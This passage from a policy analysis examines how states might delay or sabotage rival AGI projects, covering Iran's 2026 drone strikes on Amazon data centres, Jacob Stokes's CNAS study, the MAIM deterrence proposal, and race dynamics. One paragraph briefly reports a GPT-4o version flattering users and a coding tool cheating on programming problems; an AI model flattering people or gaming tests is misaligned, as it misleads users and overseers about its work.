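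Preventive attacks on nuclear programmes may also be becoming more common. Horschig's *Turning a Blind Eye* introduces a newer dataset of these attacks from 1942 to 2023 and finds a rising trend, although there are few cases.

### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after Khamenei's death, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another exploded near a third in Bahrain. Amazon said the strikes damaged the buildings and cut power, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). The Uptime Institute, which advises the data centre industry, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

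The attack knocked out banking, payments, and ride-hailing and food delivery apps in parts of the region, according to *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026). Amazon divides its Emirati data centres into three groups so that customers can switch to another if one fails, but the strikes disabled two at once.

Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported two days later that Amazon had warned customers recovery would be "prolonged". Iran hit the company's sites several more times during the war. After a truce, Amazon still expected repairs to take months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*.

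The American military uses Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, but it has not said whether the strikes affected its work. There is no sign that Iran was trying to stop anyone from training a model. It was retaliating in a war that had already begun, and the buildings it hit were in two countries without nuclear weapons. The attacks are good evidence that drones can put a commercial data centre out of action for months, but much weaker evidence that a state would start a war by attacking one.

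### How well does the comparison with AI hold?

Nuclear programmes are easier to set back than AI projects because they depend on scarce material and a few large plants. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one main facility, and Fuhrmann thinks attacks are much less likely to succeed when a programme has several. A country that knows how to build a bomb still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which can take years to produce. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a file that its owner can copy to several places. Even an unfinished model may survive an attack, because engineers regularly save their progress during training and could continue in another data centre.

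Advanced chips, which very few companies can make, are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium. Large AI projects need so many chips that they are vulnerable to sabotage for now, but Barnett and Scher (2025) warn in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that this could change. An attack would hurt China more than the United States because China would find it harder to replace its chips.

A large data centre also has many more users than a nuclear plant. An attack on an American cloud company could disrupt hospitals and banks in dozens of countries, perhaps including the attacker's own. That should make governments more reluctant to attack, though civilian use has not always protected a site. Israel bombed Osirak even though it was officially a civilian reactor, and during its war with Iran, Iraq repeatedly bombed a power station that West Germany was helping to build.

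A short delay could also matter more in a race to AGI than it did in the nuclear case. In 1964 a delay of four or five years did not seem worth the risk, and a few months would have seemed trivial. But the best Chinese open model is only about three months behind the best public American ones, so if China could stop all American progress for six months while continuing its own, it might take the lead. To do that, it would have to disable many data centres at once and protect its own from retaliation. Iran damaged only three of Amazon's hundreds of data centres.

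An attack might also strengthen the rival's resolve, as one did in Iraq. China's leaders have so far not started a national AGI project, but an American attack on a Chinese laboratory could give them a strong reason to start one in secret and under military control. An attack on American companies could do the same in the United States.

None of the attacks described here hit a major nuclear power's programme on its own territory. Israel already had nuclear weapons when Iraq fired missiles at its main nuclear site in 1991, but the missiles landed nowhere near the site, and the Gulf War was already under way. Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields shows that nuclear weapons do not deter every attack on a state's own soil, but Ukraine was defending itself against an invasion, so it had much less to lose than a country at peace. The closest parallel to the AGI scenario is the Soviet threat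 against China in 1969. The Soviet Union held back even though China had only a rudimentary arsenal. China now has hundreds of nuclear warheads, and the United States has thousands.

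## What could a state do to a rival's AI project, and would the threat keep the peace?

A state that fears a rival's AI project has several options short of bombing it. It could negotiate, cut off the rival's supply of chips, steal the technology, secretly sabotage the work or launch a cyberattack. These options differ in how long they could delay the project, how soon the rival could recover, and how likely they are to start a war.

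### From talks to missiles

Diplomacy can delay a project only as long as the rival agrees to wait. Talking is unlikely to start a war, but it can make the other options harder. A government that warns a rival to stop reveals some of what its spies know, and the rival may use the time to move or hide its work. A government also planning a surprise attack would be tempted to skip the warning.

Denying a rival chips works slowly. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that American chip controls are aimed at AI, because advanced systems need so much compute. It puts the number of chips used to train GPT-4 at about 25,000 and cites estimates that the figure could reach millions by 2030. If requirements grow like that, a state that cannot buy chips falls further behind each year. But it can keep using the chips it already has, so a ban on sales imposed a few months before it was due to finish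 building AGI would achieve almost nothing.

Chip controls are public, so the target knows whom to blame and usually responds with trade measures of its own. In 2025, for example, China restricted exports of rare earths that American manufacturers need. China could not restrict American AI companies' chip supplies as the United States has restricted those of Chinese companies, because American companies do not buy their chips from China. The nearest equivalent would be to cut off Taiwan's chip factories with a blockade or an invasion, which could itself start a war.

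Espionage does not slow the rival. A state that steals a model will fall behind again when the rival finishes its next one, unless it can improve the stolen model equally fast. It also needs enough chips to run the model. Governments rarely go to war over spying, and American officials have become quite open about doing it. In September 2026 Michael Ellis, the deputy director of the CIA, described private Chinese companies in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology as legitimate targets, according to Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese tabloid Global Times.

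Spying on a laboratory can still be dangerous, because the target may not know what the spies want. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, the political scientist Ben Buchanan pointed out that hackers need much the same access to copy files as to damage them. An American company that found Chinese hackers in its network might conclude that they meant to wreck a training run. Stealing the rival's AI also does not help a state that fears an accident, because if the AI is hard to control, a second government now has the same problem.

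Covert sabotage means making the work go wrong without the engineers knowing why. It could delay them by months if they blamed their own mistakes. Once they discovered the tampering, they could restore a copy of the model saved before it began, but they would first have to find out when that was. They might still distrust their results after the damage was repaired.

Ordinary faults often interrupt large training runs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. So many ordinary failures would help a saboteur hide, but they could also lead a nervous government to blame a rival for a faulty chip. If the engineers never noticed the sabotage, they might release a damaged model that behaved unpredictably, which could cause the kind of accident an attacker had feared.

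An open cyberattack might shut down a laboratory's computers for days or weeks, or longer if it destroyed equipment. The attacker could probably use the same method only once, because the defenders would fix the weakness. Investigators can often work out who was responsible, but it takes time. The American and British governments did not publicly blame Russia for the NotPetya virus until February 2018, eight months after it hit Ukraine in June 2017. NotPetya also spread to companies around the world, and an attack on an AI company could do the same.

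Missiles would do the most visible damage. Data centres are costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. When Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in March 2026, water from the fire suppression systems did further damage. How quickly a company recovered would depend mainly on whether it could get new chips. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI filled a former factory in Memphis with 100,000 AI chips in 122 days. An American company with priority access to chips might therefore recover in months, while a Chinese one might need much longer.

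A missile strike would also kill people, and the target would usually know within minutes who had fired. It is by far the most likely of these options to start a war. The attacker would probably call the data centre a military target. Brookings reports that Iranian state media said the site in Bahrain had supported American military and intelligence operations.

Researchers would keep what they had learned after any of these attacks. A team that has trained one model can train the next one faster because it knows which ideas failed. Bombing one building also would not destroy copies of a finished model stored elsewhere. An attack would therefore be most effective early in the project, when the evidence that the rival is building AGI is weakest.

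### What Stokes proposed

In an August 2026 study for CNAS, Jacob Stokes recommended that the American government start preparing for this choice. He wants officials to rehearse a scenario in which China is close to AGI, so that they can work out when and how the United States might step in. He also wants the government to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first, and to raise AGI in its talks with China about AI.

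Stokes discusses military strikes in the body of his study but not in its summary. The South China Morning Post made them the main point of its 4 September story, which The Star reprinted (*US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026)). According to the story, Stokes wrote that the US government should consider whether diplomatic, espionage, cyber or kinetic measures could keep China from getting AGI first. The kinetic measures include strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, possibly before it is finished. Officials would have to choose targets and weapons and weigh the risk of a general war. Stokes also argued that China's record of stealing American technology would justify stealing a Chinese AGI.

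At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He compared this to the early nuclear age, when officials learned how the bomb worked and used the science to work out policy.

Stokes calls bombing the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to Developpez.com's *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. He is less worried about hacking, and Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as writing that cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". That may be right for an attack that ruins a few weeks of work, but it is harder to believe of one that shuts down a country's most valuable companies, which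 no state has yet done to a nuclear power.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, told the South China Morning Post that striking Chinese data centres over how China might use them would be "the height of recklessness". He warned that such a strike could start a war between two nuclear powers. Better intelligence would not fully answer his objection, because a state that knew exactly what was in a data centre still could not be sure what its owner would do in future.

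But Hartung's criticism applies to carrying out a strike, while Stokes mainly recommends an exercise. Planning can make leaders more cautious. The American officials who studied an attack on China's nuclear sites in the 1960s found that it would delay the program by only a few years, and decided against it. An exercise about AGI might likewise show that the United States did not know which buildings mattered. But it could also make leaders less cautious if it left a president with a detailed plan for bombing and only vague ideas about other options.

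### How the story spread

The South China Morning Post's headline described a call for the United States to "consider" strikes. Other accounts dropped that word, as in the title of OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents. Wilkins wrote that Stokes assumes AGI is inevitable, but Stokes only asks what would follow if it were imminent or already existed.

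The Taiwanese outlet Yam News was more careful and separated the written recommendations from what Stokes said at the online event. Aboluowang, a Chinese-language site hostile to the Communist Party, reported that Stokes later explained on social media that the options apply to whichever country is behind. That fits the passage on sabotage that Wilkins quotes, in which Stokes writes about a "laggard state" and a "leading state". On this reading, the study also covers a Chinese attack on American data centres, a possibility few of the news stories mentioned.

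Most coverage in China treated the study as a threat. Guancha, a nationalist news site, conceded that a think tank's report is not government policy, but said that discussing such strikes openly poisons the atmosphere. Kankan News, a Shanghai broadcaster, attributed the talk of strikes to American anxiety in the headline of its interview with Peng Jiahao, a researcher at an AI institute in the city.

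Hu Xijin went further, writing on 4 September that China should treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war. He said it should respond by hitting American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, as well as targets in the United States. He suggested putting a conventional warhead on an intercontinental missile, and said China should have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible. Hu is retired and was writing as a private citizen. He said he did not want a war and hoped that a firm response would make Americans afraid to start one.

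Under his plan, a conflict over a data centre could quickly become nuclear. American radar operators who saw an intercontinental missile coming from China could not tell that its warhead was conventional. The president would have perhaps half an hour to decide whether to believe any Chinese assurance that it was.

Neither government has adopted these ideas. When the argument began, American and Chinese officials were preparing for their first formal talks on AI safety, according to Yam News. Still, Hu thought Stokes's views worth taking seriously because Stokes had worked for one president and might work for another. An American analyst might likewise take Hu seriously because he edited a Party newspaper for many years.

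### How MAIM is supposed to work

Hu would deter attacks on AI projects by threatening retaliation, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would use the threat of such attacks to deter a bid for AI dominance. Their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is the most developed theory of how threats against AI projects might keep the peace.

States that fear domination by a rival, or a rival's loss of control over its AI, have a strong reason to stop the rival's project. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that such states will sabotage any serious bid for dominance. A state that expects sabotage should see that its bid would fail, and hold back.

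Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers, in that each could wreck the others' projects and would have good reason to. They do not claim that any government has announced such a policy. They recommend strengthening the arrangement, since states that merely happen to be vulnerable to one another might blunder into war.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder that begins with espionage and rises through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres to threats against assets unrelated to AI. They think physical strikes will probably be unnecessary. A state would start low and climb only if its rival carried on. Each step is meant to show that the attacker is serious while leaving the rival time to stop.

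For deterrence to be stable, each side has to know roughly what the other will do and why. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) recommends that governments discuss which activities would provoke sabotage and connect their threats to specific security interests. It also recommends that governments let one another verify what happens in their data centres, and avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that they appear to be preparing a bid for dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* adds that companies should build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

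The advice about protection is hard to follow. Companies need good security to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing their models, and *Superintelligence Strategy* calls for better security for that reason. A Chinese official who saw an American laboratory tighten its security would have to guess whom it was trying to keep out. Frelinger and Mueller take the opposite approach to MAIM and want to make AI projects more resilient, so that attacking them achieves less.

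### Why it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. Nuclear deterrence relies mainly on the threat of punishment, which succeeds if nobody ever has to carry it out. A state may build as many missiles as it likes, but it will suffer terribly if it uses them.

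Under MAIM, a state threatens to disable a rival's AI capability before anyone has used it, which strategists call deterrence by denial. The state carrying out the threat has to act on a forecast, because it has not been attacked and may never be. In nuclear deterrence, each side threatens to retaliate if attacked, rather than to bomb the other's missile factories beforehand.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from MAD, but say critics judge it by the wrong standard. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, and Oscar Delaney had argued that retaliation would be less reliable under MAIM than under MAD, and that a victim might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that neither point defeats MAIM, because it does not depend on retaliation. A state that expects somebody to ruin its project has a reason to hold back even if it will never find out who did it. They also aim for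 less than permanent peace, hoping MAIM will hold off a dangerous race for some years until governments can agree on something better.

They do, however, want a government to use small acts of sabotage to signal its growing discomfort. The target can only understand that message if it knows it was attacked and by whom. A secret attack that looks like a software fault might slow the project, but it would not warn the target. The attacker could privately admit to it, though that would give up some of the advantages of secrecy.

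In September 2025, between the first American strikes on Iran and the wider war of 2026, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison now counts against their case, since repeated attacks did not produce a stable understanding even with a country that had no nuclear weapons and whose leaders had seen plenty of warnings.

### Where is the red line?

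A threat is easier to obey if the target knows what would trigger it. Critics of MAIM say it has no clear red lines, or thresholds that would provoke sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that nobody could build a policy around the arrival of "AGI", for example, because experts do not agree on what the word means.

Hendrycks and Khoja draw their own red line at an intelligence recursion, meaning AI research that AI systems carry out entirely by themselves. They think sabotage would clearly be justified if a rival had a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation without human help. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, objected that a recursion could reach superintelligence in days or weeks, in which case rivals would learn that the line had been crossed only after it was too late. Hendrycks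 and Khoja reply that it would take months to years according to most projections. If those projections prove too optimistic, they say, governments could use the same inspections to enforce an earlier line.

They also argue that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested that threshold. Similarly, laws that require people to act "reasonably" influence their behaviour even though nobody can list every unreasonable act.

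The comparison with power grids has a weakness. A blackout is obvious, and America's rivals have no ordinary reason to come close to causing one. But AI companies have strong commercial reasons to automate their research, and they do it gradually. A company whose AI does 90% of its research this year may let it do 95% next year. It could keep one engineer to approve each experiment and truthfully deny that its research was fully autonomous. Even METR, with its unusual access to Anthropic, was very unsure how much AI was speeding up research there. A foreign government would have more trouble telling when a company had crossed the line.

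Laws about reasonable behaviour also rely on courts to settle disputed cases. In a dispute over AI, the government that felt threatened would decide for itself whether its rival had acted reasonably.

### Acting on poor information

Arnold raised a closely related objection, that states cannot see one another's AI projects well enough for MAIM to work. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND similarly warned that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too soon.

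Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these are problems with any race to superintelligence. A government that knew nothing about MAIM would still fear its rival and have poor information, and might still attack by mistake. They suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging the leaders or stealing their models. They argue that MAIM would at least encourage governments to share information and to start with small attacks.

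This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that rejecting MAIM would remove the danger, but it does not show that MAIM reduces the danger, because a doctrine can change how governments respond to uncertain evidence. Suppose an alarm has a 30% chance of being right. A government with no policy of sabotage might ask for more evidence. One that had publicly promised to sabotage dangerous projects would have trained hackers ready and would worry that doing nothing would ruin its credibility, so it might act on the same alarm.

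Starting low on the escalation ladder reduces the harm from a mistake, since a state can recover from a ruined training run much more easily than from a missile strike. But this approach only works if the victim sees the attack as limited. A government that discovers hackers in its leading laboratory does not know whether the intrusion is the whole attack or the beginning of a larger one.

Better inspections would help with both problems. Hendrycks and Khoja list ways to verify where chips are and to use AI to help check data centres, and they think the threat of sabotage would give governments a reason to accept these checks. That seems possible, but if sabotage comes before the inspections, each side may refuse to let inspectors in because they might help the other side choose its targets.

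### Could sabotage stop a project spread over many sites?

MAIM also requires sabotage to work. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that it would, at least for now. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Information leaks from most laboratories, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting all of this would take so much time and money that a company that tried might lose the race.

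That argument is strongest for a project that needs one enormous data centre. It is weaker if a state can spread the work across many sites or move it after an attack. Suppose an American project uses 20% of the country's AI compute, and China destroys that 20%. The other 80% would still be doing ordinary commercial work, and if the president took over a quarter of it, the project would have as much compute as before.

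China would have to destroy 90% of all American AI compute to hold the project to half its original speed, because the remaining 10% would be half of what the project had been using. The example assumes that the government would give the project every remaining chip and that its speed depends only on compute. In practice, moving the work would take time, and the chips' owners would object. Still, an attack on one project could become an attack on a whole industry, which the United States would be far more likely to treat as war.

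China would be easier to slow down because it has far fewer chips to spare. That could change as better algorithms let companies train strong models with less compute. Hendrycks and Khoja wrote their reply more than a year before Kaplan disclosed how little compute most of Anthropic's 2026 models had needed. If the compute needed keeps falling, dangerous projects will become easier to hide and harder to disable.

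Even a temporary delay may be useful. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that a rival that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection instead of research. It might also choose safer methods if its opponents threatened only the riskiest ones. But an attacker that wanted a lasting delay would have to strike repeatedly, and the target would learn from each attack.

### Would the threat be credible enough?

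Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubt that the threat of sabotage would make a state stop its AI project. A government would lose the project by giving it up, just as it would if it continued and suffered an attack, so it may as well continue. Abecassis similarly argued that sabotage would not hurt a determined state enough to deter it.

A simple calculation shows when they are right. Count the present situation as 0 and success in the race as worth 1. Let q be the chance that sabotage stops the project, L the loss if it does, and S the value of holding back. The state will carry on if

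(1 − q) − qL > S

Suppose sabotage costs the state only the money already spent (L = 0.1), and holding back preserves the present situation (S = 0). The state carries on unless it thinks sabotage has more than about a 91% chance of working, which few attackers could promise. If sabotage caused much wider harm and L rose to 1, a chance above 50% would be enough to deter the state. But wider harm also makes retaliation and war more likely.

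The threat of sabotage deters less if stopping is dangerous. Suppose the state fears that its rival will keep going in secret, so that S = −0.5. With L = 0.1, it carries on even if sabotage is certain to work, because losing its project is less bad than stopping while the rival wins. With L = 1, it still carries on unless sabotage has more than a 75% chance of working. The threat therefore needs to come with a believable promise that a state which stops will be safe. Thomas Schelling made the same point about deterrence in general, that a threat gives someone a reason to obey only if obeying spares them.

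Hendrycks and Khoja do not claim that MAIM would always stop a race. They say that if a rival continued anyway, small attacks would still slow it down, and its refusal to talk would reveal its intentions. Other states could then justify stronger measures. This makes the policy useful even when deterrence fails, but it also means that failed deterrence leads to escalation. A state might refuse to stop because it was aggressive or because it thought its rival was, and its opponents would have trouble telling which.

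Critics also doubt that governments would make the threat. Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis suggest that leaders might not take superintelligence seriously enough to sabotage a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and military hackers do not need much persuading, since their job already includes spying on rivals and preparing to disrupt their technology. Their willingness may be enough for the lower steps of the ladder, but a president or a general secretary would have to approve anything that might start a war.

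Wildeford and Delaney question whether one state could get far enough ahead to dominate the others, because the United States and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a lead of a few months could become overwhelming once AI systems do the work of improving AI. Their case for threatening sabotage therefore depends heavily on a fast intelligence explosion. If progress is slower, a state in second place has less reason to sabotage the leader, and its threat to do so is harder to believe.

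Delaney later recast the case for MAIM as three claims that lead to two conclusions. Such an argument can be weak even if each step seems likely. Suppose there is a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it powerless, a 70% chance that it would then threaten serious sabotage, and a 70% chance that the United States would then back down. The chance of all three is only about 34%. The worst outcome would be for China to carry out a threat that American leaders had dismissed as a bluff.

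Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also call the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja think this confuses self-defence with aggression, because the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one. They expect international norms to change as governments understand the stakes, and they compare this to mutual assured destruction, an idea that would have seemed absurd in 1930.

States would disagree about who was seeking dominance. The United States leads, so MAIM would for now mostly give China a reason to sabotage American companies. American leaders say they want a decisive and enduring advantage in AI, which Chinese officials could reasonably describe as a bid for dominance. An American president would be very unlikely to accept an attack on OpenAI or Google as Chinese self-defence. If a Chinese company took the lead, Americans would probably find the argument for sabotage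 much more persuasive.

### The incentive to strike early

Nuclear deterrence is stable partly because waiting is safe. A state with hidden submarines can retaliate next week as well as today, so it does not have to act on an uncertain warning. A state that relies on sabotage cannot safely wait, because it may be losing its ability to stop the rival.

Suppose Chinese hackers have secret access to an American laboratory, and each month there is a 10% chance that the laboratory finds and closes it. They have only about a 28% chance of still having access after a year. If they also expect the laboratory to make a breakthrough within that year, they have a reason to use their access soon, even if the evidence is weak. An American government with a spy in a Chinese laboratory would face the same pressure.

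Any sign that the rival was improving its security would add to the pressure. New guards, a move to a remote site or a ban on foreign staff could mean that the chance to sabotage the project was about to disappear. This is why Hendrycks and Khoja ask states not to protect their AI too heavily. But a state that follows their advice has to trust its rival not to exploit its openness, and MAIM seemed necessary because rivals lack that trust.

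Hendrycks and Khoja mainly answer that the alternative is worse. They argue that escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and do not cooperate, and that a secretive race between heavily protected projects would lead to panic. MAIM would at least give frightened governments an option to try before considering war, and a reason to discuss where the limits are.

They are probably right that governments will prepare to sabotage one another's AI whether or not anyone names the practice. Whether the threat keeps the peace depends mostly on the parts of their proposal that resemble arms control, such as inspections, agreed limits and some assurance for a state that stops its project. Without them, a government that is good at sabotage may be safer in the short term but give its rival more reason to hide its project, speed it up or attack first.

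## How could AGI destabilise relations before anyone uses it?

Even without sabotage, governments could harm one another by preparing for AGI. A government that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage may cut corners on safety, hide its work, put its nuclear forces on higher alert or compete harder over Taiwan. It may also start to attribute unrelated events to the AGI race. Some of this has already happened, but mostly among AI companies.

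### Racing with less care

The best evidence is of carelessness by AI companies, which Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, collects in his chapter for Perry World House. Around 2023, companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months. By 2025, their own documents described outside testing that lasted from a few days to a few weeks. Brundage accepts that companies had become better at testing, which explains some of the change, but they should then also have fixed more problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and users reported that Anthropic's coding tool cheated on programming problems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all written into their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did.

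These companies mostly competed with one another, so the evidence does not show that fear of China made them careless. Among governments, the clearest sign is Hegseth's instruction to the Pentagon to accept imperfect alignment for the sake of speed. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, predicts a much worse "suicide region" in which both governments know that AGI is unsafe but fear the other side getting it first even more, so one of them launches an unfinished system. No government is known to have faced that choice.

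### Secrecy

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, points out that developers can copy, hide or selectively reveal code, which nobody can do with a missile silo. A state that is open about its AI may lose its advantage to a rival that is not. Both therefore have a reason to keep their AI secret, even if both would be safer with more openness.

So far most of the secrecy is commercial, and it is increasing in some areas and decreasing in others. A secret government project, which is still only a prediction, would leave the rival to assume the worst. It would probably also cut off contact between researchers in the two countries, who are among the few people able to judge whether an alarming rumour is plausible.

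### Nuclear forces on higher alert

A nuclear state that expects AGI to threaten its deterrent has several ways to protect that deterrent, whether or not the fear is justified. It can build more warheads so that some survive an attack. It can also prepare to launch as soon as its sensors report incoming missiles, let commanders fire without waiting for orders from the capital, or automate part of the launch decision. All of these make a disarming strike harder, but most also make an accidental war more likely.

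In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more. He had only minutes to think. If Soviet leaders had expected a sudden American strike to destroy their command system, they might have given an officer in his position even less time, or no say at all.

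Rendall and colleagues cite another Soviet system, the "dead hand", as a precedent for automating launch decisions. The Soviet Union built it to order retaliation if an attack had killed the leadership. The researchers think automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground, and warn that an AI could inherit its designers' biases, miss something a person would grasp intuitively, or be deceived by an enemy. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of nuclear weapons, but a frightened government could reverse that position.

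China's nuclear arsenal is already growing fast. The Pentagon's estimate rose from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024. Analysts found the new silo fields in satellite pictures in 2021, before most governments were thinking about AGI, so AGI did not start this build-up. American missile defences and accurate conventional weapons are more likely causes. But AGI could give China a reason to continue, and the new missiles could make American officials more worried about a Chinese AGI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) notes that the build-up has cast some doubt on China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

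### Taiwan's chip plants

People in Taiwan have long hoped that TSMC's factories protect the island, because a war would cut off China's supply of chips too. American export controls weaken that protection. If Chinese companies already cannot buy the best chips, China loses less if a war stops the factories, while the United States loses as much as before.

This argument is about incentives, and there is no good evidence that those incentives have changed China's plans. China was flying military aircraft near Taiwan and rehearsing blockades for political reasons well before leaders talked about AGI.

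The danger also depends on how long the race lasts. A blockade of Taiwan, like a ban on chip sales, would do little to stop a project six months from success, but it could do great damage to one that was five years away. The slower the expected progress, the more reason there is to worry about Taiwan rather than data centres.

TSMC now also makes advanced chips in Arizona, which affects when China might move against Taiwan. A Chinese leader who mainly wanted to slow American AI would have a reason to act before the Arizona plants could replace the Taiwanese ones. But a leader who mainly wanted Taiwan would have a reason to wait, since the United States might be less willing to fight for the island once it needed the factories there less. If China instead took the lead in AI using its own chips, the United States could not physically disrupt the factories without attacking China itself, because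 they are on the mainland.

### Ordinary crises

Suspicion could turn an accident into a crisis. A power failure might stop a large data centre in Texas while the Chinese navy was exercising near Taiwan. In a calm year, engineers would look for a faulty transformer. If American officials believed that China was desperate to interrupt a training run, they might look for hackers first and suspect that the exercise was a cover. Chinese officials could make the same mistake if a customs dispute held up a shipment of chips.

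No military crisis is known to have begun this way, and the damage observed so far is political. A 2026 text hosted by Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, says that talk of an "AI race" makes it hard to propose cooperation without appearing to concede an advantage. It adds that trust is becoming both more necessary and harder to rebuild.

Brundage fears that automated weapons could turn a misunderstanding into a "flash war" before any leader knew what was happening. He takes the name from the flash crash of May 2010, when automated trading helped to push American share prices down by about 9% within minutes. Prices mostly recovered that day and the exchanges cancelled some of the trades, but the sinking of a ship could not be undone. A flash war could happen without AGI, because it requires only two sets of fast systems that respond to each other. But a race to AGI would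 give both militaries a reason to install such systems before testing them properly.

### Would a faster race be safer?

Kreps argues for speed because she sees the ambiguous period before AGI as dangerous. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood each other poorly and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In 2025 she expected full AGI to be 15 to 30 years away, which would mean a long period of guesswork.

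Kreps also expects AGI itself to help. Governments could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade, or how sanctions would affect the rival's economy. If both sides ran similar simulations, they might at least agree on which actions were dangerous. She recognises that the system could make errors or reinforce a government's false assumptions, and wants militaries to test for this early.

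Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He thinks the balance of power could then change within weeks or months. By contrast, Cold War leaders had years to develop the idea of mutual assured destruction and build up contacts between their militaries, and they set up a hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis frightened them. Brundage also fears a preventive attack by a state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent.

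The disagreement is partly about how much a faster race would raise the annual risk of war. If a slow race lasted ten years with a 2% chance of war each year, the total chance of war would be about 18%. A two-year race with the same annual risk would lower the total to about 4%. But if the rush raised the annual risk to 10%, the total would be about 19%. Making the race five times shorter lowers the total risk only if the annual risk rises less than about fivefold.

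Kreps's argument also assumes that governments can watch the race, seeing test results and the size of training runs even if the code stays secret. The editors of the collection ask whether competition makes this openness less likely. If it does, AI would advance quickly without governments clearly seeing each other's progress, which neither author wants.

It would support Kreps's view if alarms and crises were most common where governments disagreed most about a rival's progress, and if better information calmed them. Evidence for Brundage's view would be accidents becoming more frequent as development sped up, even among developers who could see one another's work. American AI companies are a partial test, because they can try a competitor's new model within hours of its release and have still cut corners. This supports Brundage on accidents but is little evidence about war.

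AI has advanced very quickly since Brundage and Kreps wrote, but that speed has not brought much clarity so far. Even METR's evaluators could not confidently judge how much AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic. Some evidence does support Kreps. By September 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting. Rapid, visible progress seems to have made both governments pay attention to a common danger, though Brundage would reply that the progress had also created that danger.

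### When both sides race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race as a game between two countries. Each chooses, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risks. Exactly one country develops AGI. The winner gets a payoff of A and the loser gets B, which is smaller but still positive because the loser can use the technology too.

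If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. Acceleration by either country costs both of them c, which stands for accidents, misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers. Both countries will accelerate, whatever they expect of the other, if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is how much a country's expected winnings rise if it accelerates while its rival does not. If A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 60 = 12. The table shows what a country can expect for shared costs of 8 and 20.

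| What the two countries do | Payoff if c = 8 | Payoff if c = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 70 | 70 |
| This country accelerates alone | 74 | 62 |
| Both accelerate | 62 | 50 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 50 | 38 |

With c = 8, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. It gets 74 instead of 70 if its rival holds back, and 62 instead of 50 if its rival accelerates. Both therefore accelerate and get 62, although each would get 70 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which two suspects betray each other even though both would be better off staying silent.

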